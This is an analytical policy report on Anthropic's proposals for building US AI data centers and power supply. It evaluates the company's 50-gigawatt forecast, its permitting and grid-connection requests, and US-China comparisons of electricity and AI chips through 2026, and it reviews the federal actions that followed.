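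Anthropic reached 50 gigawatts by assuming that five companies would each need 5 gigawatts for a training run and an equal amount for inference. It did not estimate how much computing power China would have in 2028, how big a lead the United States should keep, or how much the armed forces would use, so the total would be the same if China canceled every data center it was planning. Anthropic used the figures on Chinese power plants to argue for building faster, not to work out how much to build.

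The outside forecasts also cannot show how much power a country would need to stay ahead of a rival, because they predict what companies will buy. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), the SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic cited, estimated how many AI chips manufacturers would ship and how much power each would draw. It compared the result with data on more than 3,500 North American data centers and tracked some construction sites by satellite. RAND extrapolated from trends in chip production. These are sensible ways to predict purchases.

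Anthropic connected the forecast to the need by writing that the United States must "keep pace with global AI growth" to remain at the frontier. In effect, this meant that the United States should keep its share of the world's data center power, which was almost half. But that share is a poor measure of security, because it would fall if Germany and Japan built more data centers, which would not help China.

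If the government's only goal were for an American company to have the best model, Anthropic's forecast implies that it would need one 5-gigawatt training site in 2028, or perhaps two or three in case a project failed. The other training sites would allow American companies to compete with each other, and the half of the 50 gigawatts not meant for training would serve customers.

Anthropic has a reasonable answer. The American lead comes from competition among several companies, and nobody can know in advance which of them will train the best model in 2028. Revenue from customers helps pay for the next training run, so if a country built only enough capacity for training, its companies might no longer be able to afford to train. Nobody knows how much computing would be enough to stay ahead of China, because that depends on what China builds and what the next models can do. Without that number,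 what the leading companies intend to build is a fair starting point for planning.

A better defense starts from the March letter's warning that American developers might move their most valuable models to countries that might steal them. To prevent that, the United States would need to supply at home whatever power those developers would otherwise look for abroad, so industry demand is the right quantity to use.

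IFP makes this case in more detail than Anthropic does. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, and their sovereign wealth funds can pay construction costs up front. IFP says data centers in the United Arab Emirates were expected to triple their power use between 2022 and 2026. It argues that American intelligence agencies can protect models better on American soil, and that the government can oversee their development more easily there.

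The risk of companies moving abroad justifies only part of the 50 gigawatts. Inference often works better near the customer, so much of the capacity for American customers would probably stay in the United States anyway. Amodei had also accepted data centers in allied countries. The 50 gigawatts were a forecast of commercial demand that Anthropic presented as a national need. The security argument is strong mainly for the capacity that would train frontier models.

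Utility customers and taxpayers could also lose money if the forecast is wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) says that if forecasts are too high, utilities may build too much and charge their customers for it, and if they are too low, blackouts become more likely. Anthropic might say that the country should prefer building too much, given what is at stake, but some of its proposals would leave taxpayers covering part of the losses if AI companies needed much less than 50 gigawatts. It noted that manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers were reluctant to expand because AI's demand for power might weaken, and it suggested federal loan guarantees for them. It also wanted the government to guarantee purchases of grid equipment when prices fell below a certain level.

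### Federal land and environmental review

Anthropic wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to offer land for data centers, mostly in the West, near other federal land where developers could build power plants. The main advantage was avoiding state and local land-use permits, which data centers on federal land do not need. Anthropic called local zoning one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail. Leasing federal land brings in review under NEPA, but Anthropic considered trading local permits for federal review "highly advantageous for builders," because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but can do little to speed up a county's.

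Zoning causes delay, but it also gives local governments control over data centers. They can restrict data centers to industrial areas or write special requirements for them, according to the AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*. A county next to a federal site would lose that control, even if the data center affected its roads, water or power lines. The institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* opposes leasing federal land for data centers altogether, because the institute sees no clear public benefit from the AI boom that would justify handing public land to private companies. Anthropic's answer was to have the government choose sites where construction would do little harm to nearby communities.

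Using federal land may also help less than expected. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) examined 17 Energy Department sites and a few private centers and retired power plants, and found that most had only moderate potential.

A developer subject to NEPA instead of local zoning would benefit from Anthropic's proposals to speed up NEPA reviews. An agency could study the general effects of data centers before anyone had chosen a site, then use that study to satisfy some or all of the requirements for a particular project. It could also reuse earlier studies, such as one the Navy completed in 2024 for a data center at an air station in California. Both methods shorten the review, but the agency might settle some questions before people near the site knew a data center was coming.

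Anthropic also wanted agencies to use categorical exclusions more often. These waive further NEPA study for kinds of projects that normally have little environmental effect. It suggested that the Bureau of Land Management borrow an exclusion from the Air Force and apply it to some geothermal plants. It also proposed that agencies write national-security exemptions into their rules so that large AI training sites could get faster reviews, and that the administration work with Congress on a narrow law exempting AI data centers on federal sites from NEPA.

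If Congress passed that law, a data center could avoid both local zoning and the federal review that would otherwise replace it. The Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act would still apply, but Anthropic suggested exploring exemptions from those too if ordinary procedures took too long. Anthropic modeled the proposal on the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted some subsidized chip factories from NEPA in 2024. Steel mills and car factories would have no similar exemption.

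### Power lines and grid connections

New power lines usually need approval from state utility commissions, even when they cross several states. According to Anthropic, new transmission projects have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, compared with about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

Anthropic proposed that the Energy Department approve some transmission lines itself under Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets the department partner with private companies to build them. State regulators ordinarily have no power over a federal agency unless Congress grants it, and the department has argued that Congress did not do so here. A private company that partnered with the department could therefore build a line without the usual state approval. Section 1222 covers only regions served by two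 federal power agencies, but Anthropic found similar powers in the 2021 infrastructure law.

Anthropic suggested using these powers for short lines of several dozen miles within one state, and charging developers instead of other electricity customers. It also proposed a public call for projects, so that the Energy Department could examine how each would affect the public. This federal review would replace a state one, but the department would be a partner in the line it was reviewing, so it would be less independent of the project than a state commission.

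On grid connections, Anthropic mostly wanted utilities to change their own procedures. They could connect a data center sooner if it agreed to use less power on days of heavy demand, study several projects together, or auction places in the queue. They could also give priority to projects critical for national security, and Anthropic counted large AI training sites among these.

If this was not enough, Anthropic thought the government might order utilities to make the connections. Besides the Defense Production Act, it pointed to Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require temporary connections in an emergency. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days. The law counts "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" as an emergency. The AI companies asking for the connections would cause that increase, so their own growth could provide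 the legal grounds for putting them first.

Anthropic called forced connections a last resort. An order forcing a connection would still require an engineering study and any necessary grid upgrades, but it would push the utility to finish them in two or three years. Other customers might wait longer unless the utility found more engineers and equipment.

The case for such orders also depends partly on how much power a training run needs, which is disputed. Developers could more easily generate 1 or 2 gigawatts on site, as EPRI expected a run to need, than the 5 gigawatts Anthropic expected. By 2026 SemiAnalysis was predicting that on-site generation would power well over half of new American data centers from 2028 onward. It also reported that gas turbine shortages had proved much easier to overcome than many people had feared.

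Anthropic's other requests were less dramatic, though several would also loosen a rule. It wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to create a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers, so that many would not have to apply individually. It wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to let data centers run backup generators more often outside emergencies, and to explore letting states write national-security exemptions into their permit rules for new sources of air pollution. It also asked for federal lending for power lines, reserves of grid equipment, and apprenticeships for electricians. These last three measures would help almost anyone building a power plant or a factory.

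### What Anthropic said about prices, costs and China

Anthropic told officials that they could carry out its proposals "while keeping prices low for ratepayers," through regulation and a larger supply of electricity. It thought developers should pay for power lines, but it did not propose a general rule that AI companies pay for everything they add to other people's bills, such as the cost of new power plants or higher wholesale prices.

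Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about the forecasts and that some of its options would have large political or economic drawbacks. The timetable in the paper's appendix, which Anthropic called a set of targets and not a forecast, left little room for delay. Agencies would choose sites by the end of 2025 and finish most environmental reviews by the middle of 2026, so that data centers could open in early 2028. Gas plants would open in late 2028, not counting the wait for turbines, so data centers could lack enough power even if the government waived every review.

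Anthropic wrote that the United States "should not adopt China's approach" to permits and construction. It reported that Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months, partly because standards are looser and many officials avoid environmental reviews or fail to enforce the rules. It thought many of these practices would violate core American values. But it warned that the United States must not lose its lead because of delays at home.

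These two positions are compatible. A government can hire more staff, combine duplicate studies and set deadlines without skipping a review. Anthropic proposed all three, and its exemptions would go through American law, which lets opponents challenge them in court. The positions are harder to reconcile in the case of the proposed NEPA exemption for data centers. It would remove a review because China builds faster, and China builds faster partly by neglecting such reviews.

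Critics also objected to the broader argument. The day after Anthropic published its report, Kneese and Woluchem (2025), in *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*, described data centers as the physical form of a belief that AI was the key to American technological supremacy. They argued that the industry and the Trump administration were treating AI's expansion as inevitable and pushing aside its effects on the climate and local economies. Anthropic discussed local effects mainly as a factor in choosing a site. It said very little about climate and wanted developers to be free to use any source of power.

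### Faster approvals without safety conditions

Anthropic attached no AI safety condition to the faster approvals it requested in July. Under its proposals, a company could lease federal land, receive an exemption from environmental review and get priority on the grid without letting the government test its models, meeting a security standard for its computers or publishing anything about its safety practices. The report does propose cybersecurity requirements, but for imported grid equipment, such as substations, that might give a foreign government hidden access.

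President Biden had called for such conditions in a January 2025 executive order on leasing federal land for AI data centers, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Like Anthropic, he justified faster construction on grounds of national security and competition with other countries. But the order told the Defense and Energy Departments to put conditions in the leases, as far as the law and the public interest allowed. Companies would have to follow security standards for the site, including the protection of model weights (a trained model's parameters, which a thief could copy). They would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the risks of models they developed or ran there, and pay for the environmental reviews, the power lines and enough new clean power to run the data center.

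IFP thought Biden's security requirements were too weak and his help with permits inadequate. It proposed giving companies faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for protecting their models against the best foreign hackers. Companies were spending too little on security, it argued, because they were racing one another and any company that spent enough on its own might fall behind. If every company had to meet the same standard to get power quickly, none would be put at a disadvantage. IFP (2025) sent this proposal to the White House in response to the same request that prompted Anthropic's March letter. The plan was part of a series of IFP papers, and Anthropic's July report cites an earlier paper in that series.

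One reason to keep safety rules separate from construction rules is that conditions on federal leases apply only to companies that use federal land, and a developer that disliked them could build on private land. A general law on testing would cover every frontier developer, wherever its computers were. Anthropic had asked for government testing and stronger lab security in March, so leaving them out of a report on construction does not show that it had stopped wanting them.

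But if the purpose of building is to keep the United States ahead of China, the security conditions matter as much as the electricity. In March Anthropic had warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage export controls, because China would get the product of American chips without having to buy them. A better model trained in a larger data center would also be more valuable to steal.

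Permits and land were also among the most useful things the government could offer in exchange for better security. On July 23, two days after Anthropic published its report, Trump signed an order on data center permits that revoked Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025), including its lease conditions.

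## The comparison with China's power and chips, tested against figures to 2026

In July 2025, Anthropic argued for building AI data centers and power plants faster in the United States, partly by comparing the country with China. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added several dozen.

The figures for new power capacity are right. China's energy regulator reported 373 gigawatts of new renewable capacity for 2024, or 86 percent of all the capacity China added, according to Xinhua's *Renewable energy accounts for 56 pct of China's total installed capacity* (2025). That implies a total of about 434 gigawatts. *Monthly China Energy Update* (Wang, 2025) gives 429. The United States added 50.5 gigawatts, according to the final figure in *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024*, from the US Energy Information Administration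 (EIA).

The ratio is about eight and a half to one, though the two countries count differently. About 40 percent of China's new solar capacity was small-scale, including rooftop panels. The American total covers only large plants, but it includes batteries, which store electricity without generating any. "About ten times" is a fair summary, and it still held in 2025, when China added 543 gigawatts, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), and the United States added 53, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

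### From capacity to electricity

Most of China's new capacity is solar, and solar panels produce nothing at night. A plant's capacity factor is the share of its maximum output that it actually delivers over a year, so

yearly energy = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor

Wang's figures are enough to work out China's capacity factors. China began 2024 with 609 gigawatts of solar panels and ended it with 887, an average of 748. At full output all year, those would have generated about 6,550 terawatt-hours. They generated 853, a capacity factor of 13 percent. Applying the same method to the other sources gives the following estimate for the plants China added in 2024.

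| Source | Added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) | Energy per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277.2 | 13% | 36 | 316 |
| Wind | 79.3 | 23.5% | 19 | 163 |
| Thermal (mostly coal) | 54.1 | 50% | 27 | 237 |
| Hydropower | 14.4 | 34% | 5 | 43 |
| Nuclear | 3.9 | 86% | 3 | 29 |
| Total | 429 | 21% | 90 | 788 |

The 429 gigawatts of capacity therefore supply about 90 gigawatts on average. As a rough check, the sources other than coal and gas would generate 551 terawatt-hours a year, and Carbon Brief's *Record surge of clean energy in 2024 halts China’s CO2 rise* reports that China's output from such sources grew by more than 500 terawatt-hours in 2024.

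Converting capacity to energy also makes the American total much smaller. Of the 53 gigawatts added in 2025, 27 were solar and 15 were batteries. If American solar farms run at about 24 percent of capacity and the other new generators at 40 percent, the year's additions supply about 11 gigawatts on average. China's 2025 additions would supply about 120, still about ten times as much, assuming that everything except wind and solar runs half the time.

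Very little of this electricity serves AI. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. China had around 11 percent of the world's AI computing, measured by power demand, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Eleven percent of 31 gigawatts is 3.4 gigawatts, which would use about 30 terawatt-hours running nonstop for a year, or 0.3 percent of the electricity China generated in 2024. Smuggled chips would raise the figure, but even doubling it would keep AI's share well under 1 percent. Wang attributes China's growing demand mainly to heavy industry, households, and a general shift from fuels to electricity.

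China could also run its existing power plants more. S&P Global reports that Chinese coal plants ran for the equivalent of 4,685 hours at full power in 2023, a little over half the year. Across all large plants, the average fell by 312 hours in 2025, to 3,119, according to Xinhua (2026). Much of that fall reflects the growing share of solar. But with almost half of its coal capacity unused, China can power a new data center fairly easily.

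### The gap in chips

Researchers compare stocks of AI chips in "H100-equivalents," named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide the number of operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number. This compares the chips' theoretical speed but ignores memory and software, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

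The gap is widest in production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. Epoch AI based Huawei's total on how much memory the company could get from each source, because memory is what it lacks most. IFP's estimate, which Feith (2026) cited in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate, is lower, at 1 to 2 percent, but it compares Huawei with all American production instead of Nvidia alone.

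The gap in installed chips is smaller and harder to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used an older method, adding up the large computing clusters identifiable from public information, but these made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. China discloses little about its clusters, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese totals from such data as lower bounds.

A newer method starts from chip sales and uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to assign the chips to their owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) used this method and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. The ratio is about fourteen to one, not counting smuggled chips.

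Epoch AI also estimated, mainly from indictments and press reports, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Google's chips were equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million. On that basis, the five American companies had about 14 million and Chinese companies about 1 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to the Chinese side reduces the American advantage to between eight and nine to one, and adding the highest estimate reduces it to between five and six to one.

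Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Customs records also have gaps. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, which is consistent with smuggling.

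In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one and argues that this lead is large enough for the United States to slow down its frontier research. That ratio fits the other estimates reasonably well, although anything from five to one to fourteen to one is defensible.

Rented computing makes the ratio more uncertain, because the ownership and smuggling estimates both leave it out. Chinese companies can rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even Virginia, and American rules generally permit this. Feith, a former national security official, also told the Senate that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had apparently been buying servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for months, through a gap in the rules that the Commerce Department addressed only at the end of May 2026.

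A rented chip changes both sides of the ratio, because Chinese users have one more and everyone else has one fewer. If Chinese companies rented a hypothetical 1 million H100-equivalents from the five American companies, an advantage of eight or nine to one in chips owned would become about five to one in chips used.

National totals also don't show how each country's chips are divided among its companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese government made its companies pool their chips while American labs kept competing, the Chinese project could be much closer in compute to any single American lab than the national ratio suggests.

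### What limits each country

China is limited mainly by chips, and its chip production is limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its factories can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area.

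Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how far electricity can make up for this. The site has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, an American data center owned by SpaceX, has 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing, so it needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

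China has enough electricity to make up for that inefficiency. If it gave all 90 gigawatts of average output from the power plants it added in 2024 to data centers equipped like Horinger, they could run the equivalent of about 30 million H100s, even with almost 30 percent of the power going to cooling and other overhead. Huawei would need more than thirty years at its 2026 rate to make chips with that much computing power. More power plants would do almost nothing for Chinese AI until China gets more chips.

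China could get chips from the United States. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in operations per second and has more memory. None had arrived by April 2026, perhaps partly because Beijing did not want them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would also be more than all the AI computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

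In the United States, electricity is a more serious constraint. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) findings reported in Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). PJM, the largest American grid operator, is preparing proposals to close a widening gap between supply and demand, the World Economic Forum reports.

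Some developers are burning gas on site because grid connections take too long. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Transformers are also under strain. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

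Money may become a problem too. From the third quarter of 2026, the five big American owners of AI chips were on track to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

None of this has stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI finds that they go from empty land to a working data center in under two years. But it tracks planned sites only after construction starts, so its figures would omit a project abandoned while waiting for a permit or a grid connection. That makes them weak evidence about how many more data centers companies would have built under easier rules, though they are good evidence that companies can build quickly in some places.

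### The 50-gigawatt forecast in late 2026

Nobody meters American AI data centers as a group, so their total power has to be estimated. Epoch AI adds up the chips that manufacturers have sold, multiplies by the power each chip can draw, and then by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and other equipment. If the world total in mid-2026 was around 31 gigawatts and the United States had about 70 percent of it, American capacity was about 22 gigawatts.

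This is far above the 5 gigawatts that EPRI and Epoch AI gave for the summer of 2025. Some of the difference is real growth, but much of it probably comes from a different counting method. The newer estimate may also be too high, because it counts chips as soon as manufacturers sell them, including any that sit in warehouses because their owners have no electricity. A power shortage would therefore hardly show in the total.

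If electrical power grows about 1.75 times a year, the United States would go from 22 gigawatts to 50 around the end of 2027 and nearly 90 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Electrical power grows more slowly because chips become more efficient. The largest single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months and its electrical power every ten, which implies that the same computing needs about 30 percent less power each year. Applying that reduction to the 2.5 times growth in computing gives the rate of 1.75.

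The IEA expects much slower growth. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, it projects that AI-focused data centers will triple their electricity use from 2025 to 2030, growing about 25 percent a year. At that rate, starting from the same 22 gigawatts, the United States would have about 38 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and reach 50 in early 2030.

The EIA's national forecast also points to slower growth. The agency expects annual American electricity use to rise by 196 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to 22 gigawatts of average demand across all customers. If data centers again accounted for half the increase, their average demand would grow by only 11 gigawatts.

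Anthropic's total of 50 gigawatts by 2028 looks about right, and it is more likely too low than too high if chip sales keep growing as they have. The RAND and Berkeley Lab forecasts that Anthropic cited were higher.

Anthropic's forecast of a 5-gigawatt training site in 2028 looks less accurate. The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,925 megawatts in 2028, or about 2.3 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. The largest site it tracks for that year, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 megawatts, or about 2.7 gigawatts with overhead. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and an error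 of that size would still leave both sites short of 5 gigawatts.

A company could still start a bigger site in early 2027 and open it by the end of 2028. If the record for site size kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 gigawatts in mid-2028. But the five largest planned sites total only 9.1 gigawatts of computing power, or 11 to 13 gigawatts with overhead. Anthropic had expected frontier training alone to need 20 to 25 gigawatts.

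The total may therefore turn out to be right even though one of the main assumptions behind it was wrong. If the United States has 50 gigawatts in 2028 but no training site above 3 gigawatts, most of that capacity will be spread over smaller data centers. Many of these will serve customers, and the security argument for them is weaker.

### An emergency, or a lead to protect

The chip figures weaken the claim that slow construction is an emergency. At the end of 2025, the five American companies had about 14 million H100-equivalents, against about 1.7 million in China, including the median estimate for smuggling. If the United States receives 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, it gains more than 16 million, while Huawei adds 0.9 million. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise from between 8 and 9 to almost 12. Even if American companies could find power for only half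 of those new Nvidia chips, they would end the year with about the same advantage they had at the start.

This calculation leaves out new smuggling, foreign rentals and H200 sales, which would help China, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would help the United States. Even so, it suggests that one bad year for American power supply would cost AI companies a great deal of revenue without bringing China close to the United States in computing.

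A power shortage lasting several years would be more dangerous. Chips give a country no advantage without electricity, and companies that cannot power them at home will look abroad, where Chinese customers may find the chips easier to rent or steal. China's memory shortage should also ease in that time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028. It does not expect Huawei to catch up this decade, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

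America's large lead in chips has also produced a much smaller lead in models, which Chan put at several months or more. Someone who expects powerful AI within a year or two could reasonably worry about losing even part of that lead in models. Because connecting a new power plant to the grid takes years, a government that acts only after the lead has shrunk will be too late.

That is a good reason to start early on transformers, power lines and connection queues, but a weaker reason to skip environmental reviews or force utilities to connect data centers, since the lead is large enough to survive some delay. China's 400 gigawatts are a stronger argument for chip controls, because China already has the electricity to run millions more advanced chips. If it could buy them, the American lead would shrink much faster than new American power plants could restore it.

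## July 2025 to late 2026: what the federal government adopted

On July 23, 2025, two days after Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, the White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, and Trump signed his order on data center permits. Like Anthropic, the White House said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid. It also complained that American environmental permitting and other rules "make it almost impossible to build" the infrastructure, as quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*.

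Anthropic welcomed the plan the same day and wrote that many of its recommendations "reflect" what the company had sent the White House in March. It praised the faster permits, the wider use of AI in government, and the support for research on how models work internally and how to control them. It also approved of the government continuing to test models for national security risks.

Anthropic's main objections were that the government did not make developers publish enough about safety and that the administration had recently decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. It also still opposed blocking state AI laws if the federal government failed to act. Anthropic mostly praised measures that would help AI companies grow, while the measures it found lacking would mostly restrict those companies or their suppliers.

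### Environmental review and federal land

Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and to the power plants, transmission lines and factories that supply them. Agencies had ten days to list their existing categorical exclusions so that other agencies could borrow them. Anthropic had suggested this kind of borrowing in its July report. The White House's environmental council was to work with agencies on new exclusions.

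The order also limits when federal funding triggers a NEPA study. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that they do not control the project enough for NEPA to apply to the aid. For example, a $4 billion federal loan for a $10 billion data center would normally not require an environmental study. Other federal decisions about the data center, such as a lease of federal land, could still require one.

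Several other parts of the order resemble Anthropic's requests. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide wetlands permit. Wildlife agencies were to do a single review of common construction activities to cover the next ten years, instead of a new one for each project. Officials could put data centers into FAST-41, a federal program that publishes a timetable for a large project's permits and tracks whether agencies keep to it, but doesn't remove any reviews.

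A car factory that needed 100 megawatts would get none of this, because only AI data centers and their suppliers can qualify. Trump justified the special treatment by national security, prosperity and scientific leadership, and did not name China in the order. The order's design comes close to a yes on the second question, whether the race frame wins exemptions from ordinary review. But the order itself exempts very few projects and mostly tells agencies to write exemptions. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* warned that much of the order would require changes to existing regulations, which would be slow and likely to bring lawsuits. NEPA also never applied to a data center on private land that needed no federal permit or money, so many developers had little to gain.

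The order also fits the security argument poorly. A project can qualify because it "protects national security," but that is one of four ways to qualify, and size or cost alone is enough. The definition of a data center covers inference as well as training, so a company could get faster permits for a site used only to run models for customers, although Anthropic's security case was strongest for sites that train frontier models.

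Trump told the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites for data centers, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases through competition. The Energy Department named its first four sites the next day: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Anthropic had asked for federal land in March and July, but Biden's order had already started a search for sites. Trump's main change was to drop Biden's lease conditions. He revoked Biden's order in one sentence, without giving a reason.

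### Power lines and grid connections

Anthropic had proposed that the Energy Department approve some transmission lines in place of state regulators. Under Trump's order, large lines that serve data centers can get the same faster permits and financial help as the data centers, but the order does not tell the department to bypass the states. The day Trump signed the order, the department canceled a $4.9 billion conditional loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a line meant to carry power from Kansas to the Midwest.

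The federal government paid more attention to grid connections. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to consider new rules for connecting very large electricity users, according to the law-firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for such users or change them. Its reasons included national security, bringing manufacturing jobs back to the United States and "leading the global race on artificial intelligence."

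FERC wanted faster studies of new connections and new kinds of service for users that can cut their demand when the grid is strained. It also wanted to stop the costs of serving large users from falling on other customers. *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commissioner, David Rosner, stressed agreements that would protect households if a planned data center never opened. FERC asked for more on costs than Anthropic had.

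These orders are weak evidence of an exemption. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that they did not change any grid operator's terms of service or prescribe new ones. They cover factories as well as data centers, so a steel mill that needs as much power could benefit too. FERC left the main questions about retail customers to the states and did not order any utility to connect a particular AI site. At the same meeting, it signaled that it might stop studying the cumulative environmental effects of new gas pipelines. That would help developers who want to burn gas at their data centers, but it would apply to pipelines serving any customer.

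This has moved slowly. For example, the grid operator PJM proposed cutting power to large users that did not bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

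Under its new plan, PJM would study power plants and large users together and cut study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Applicants would have to put up money and prove readiness earlier, to weed out speculative projects. The year saved would be part of the reduction Anthropic wanted, but utilities would still have to find transformers and build the upgrades.

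### Testing and transparency

The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, as Anthropic had asked, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Anthropic urged the government to keep investing in the center and to concentrate on the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

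A government office can test models without companies being required to submit them, though, and the Action Plan did not create the conditional duty to test that Anthropic had proposed in March. The accord that Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026 was also voluntary, and companies could apparently choose their own evaluators, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

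Anthropic also wanted one national standard requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities. It wrote that it "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic." It argued that such rules need not slow anyone down, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse.

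This is good evidence that a leading company can adopt some safety measures and stay competitive. It is weaker evidence about a legal requirement, since the companies chose the measures and could relax them if competition became harder. An opponent could use the same facts to argue that no law is needed. The plan left out transparency rules but did not reject them on the grounds that China would win, so the omission is little evidence of whether presenting AI as a race with China weakens safety scrutiny.

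### The reversals on chip sales

The government reversed its policy on chip exports several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20 to China, as Anthropic had recommended the month before, and in July it decided to allow them again. Anthropic objected that the H20 was more useful than its modest computing speed suggested. A chip's memory bandwidth limits how fast an AI model running on it can answer users. Huawei's chips had more computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched its memory bandwidth, and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips of any kind.

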